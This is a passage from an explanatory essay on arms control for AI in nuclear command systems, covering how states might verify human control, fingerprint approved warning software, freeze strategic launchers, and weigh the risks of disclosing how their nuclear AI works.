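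Verification is the weakest point of any agreement on nuclear AI. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Nuclear testing is easier to monitor because detectors can measure radiation. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* describes a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, for the United States, Russia and China to use such detectors to observe each other's subcritical experiments, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. But even visits to nuclear facilities are politically difficult. In October 2026, Chinese officials denied a CNN report that Beijing had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories.

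No instrument can measure human control in the same way. However, the owner could give a rival the digital fingerprint of an approved warning program, a short code computed from its file, and inspectors could compute it again a year later. A match would show that nobody had changed the file, without revealing its contents. It would not show what the program did, what data it received or whether the owner was using a different program instead.

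Past agreements suggest checking something simpler than software. The Quincy Institute notes that American and Soviet agreements were generally narrow in scope but had strong verification. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers, which states could largely verify from a distance. He estimates that the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers and that China has about 550, including silos without missiles. A freeze would limit how many launchers a state's targeting software could direct, even though rivals could not inspect the software, but better software could still make the existing missiles more dangerous.

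### When openness could do harm

Disclosing how its nuclear AI works helps a state reassure a rival only if the facts are reassuring. Vaddi said that American strategy includes threatening an adversary's nuclear forces, so an honest account of American targeting software might alarm Beijing more than silence does. If a state admitted that its software often failed, rivals might fear an accident or see a chance to exploit the weakness.

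Ambiguity may also deter an attack. If North Korea's enemies cannot tell how quickly it would detect an attack, they cannot be confident of destroying its missiles before it launches them. A state with a small, vulnerable force therefore has more to lose from openness than one with submarines safely at sea. An equal exchange of information between the United States and China could be much riskier for China.

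Advocates of openness can reply that a government can explain who makes decisions without revealing how well its sensors work. For example, it could announce that two officers must examine the original radar data before an alert reaches the president. A rival would learn about this safeguard but not the radar's range or the signals that fool it. An attacker would learn which officers to deceive, but would still have to find a way to do it.

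Uncertainty about American tracking software might discourage China from starting a war, but it might also lead China to build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner, even if China has no plan to attack. The United States gains relatively little from this uncertainty because it has submarines that would probably survive a first strike. It can safely disclose more about its procedures than China or North Korea can, even if neither responds in kind.
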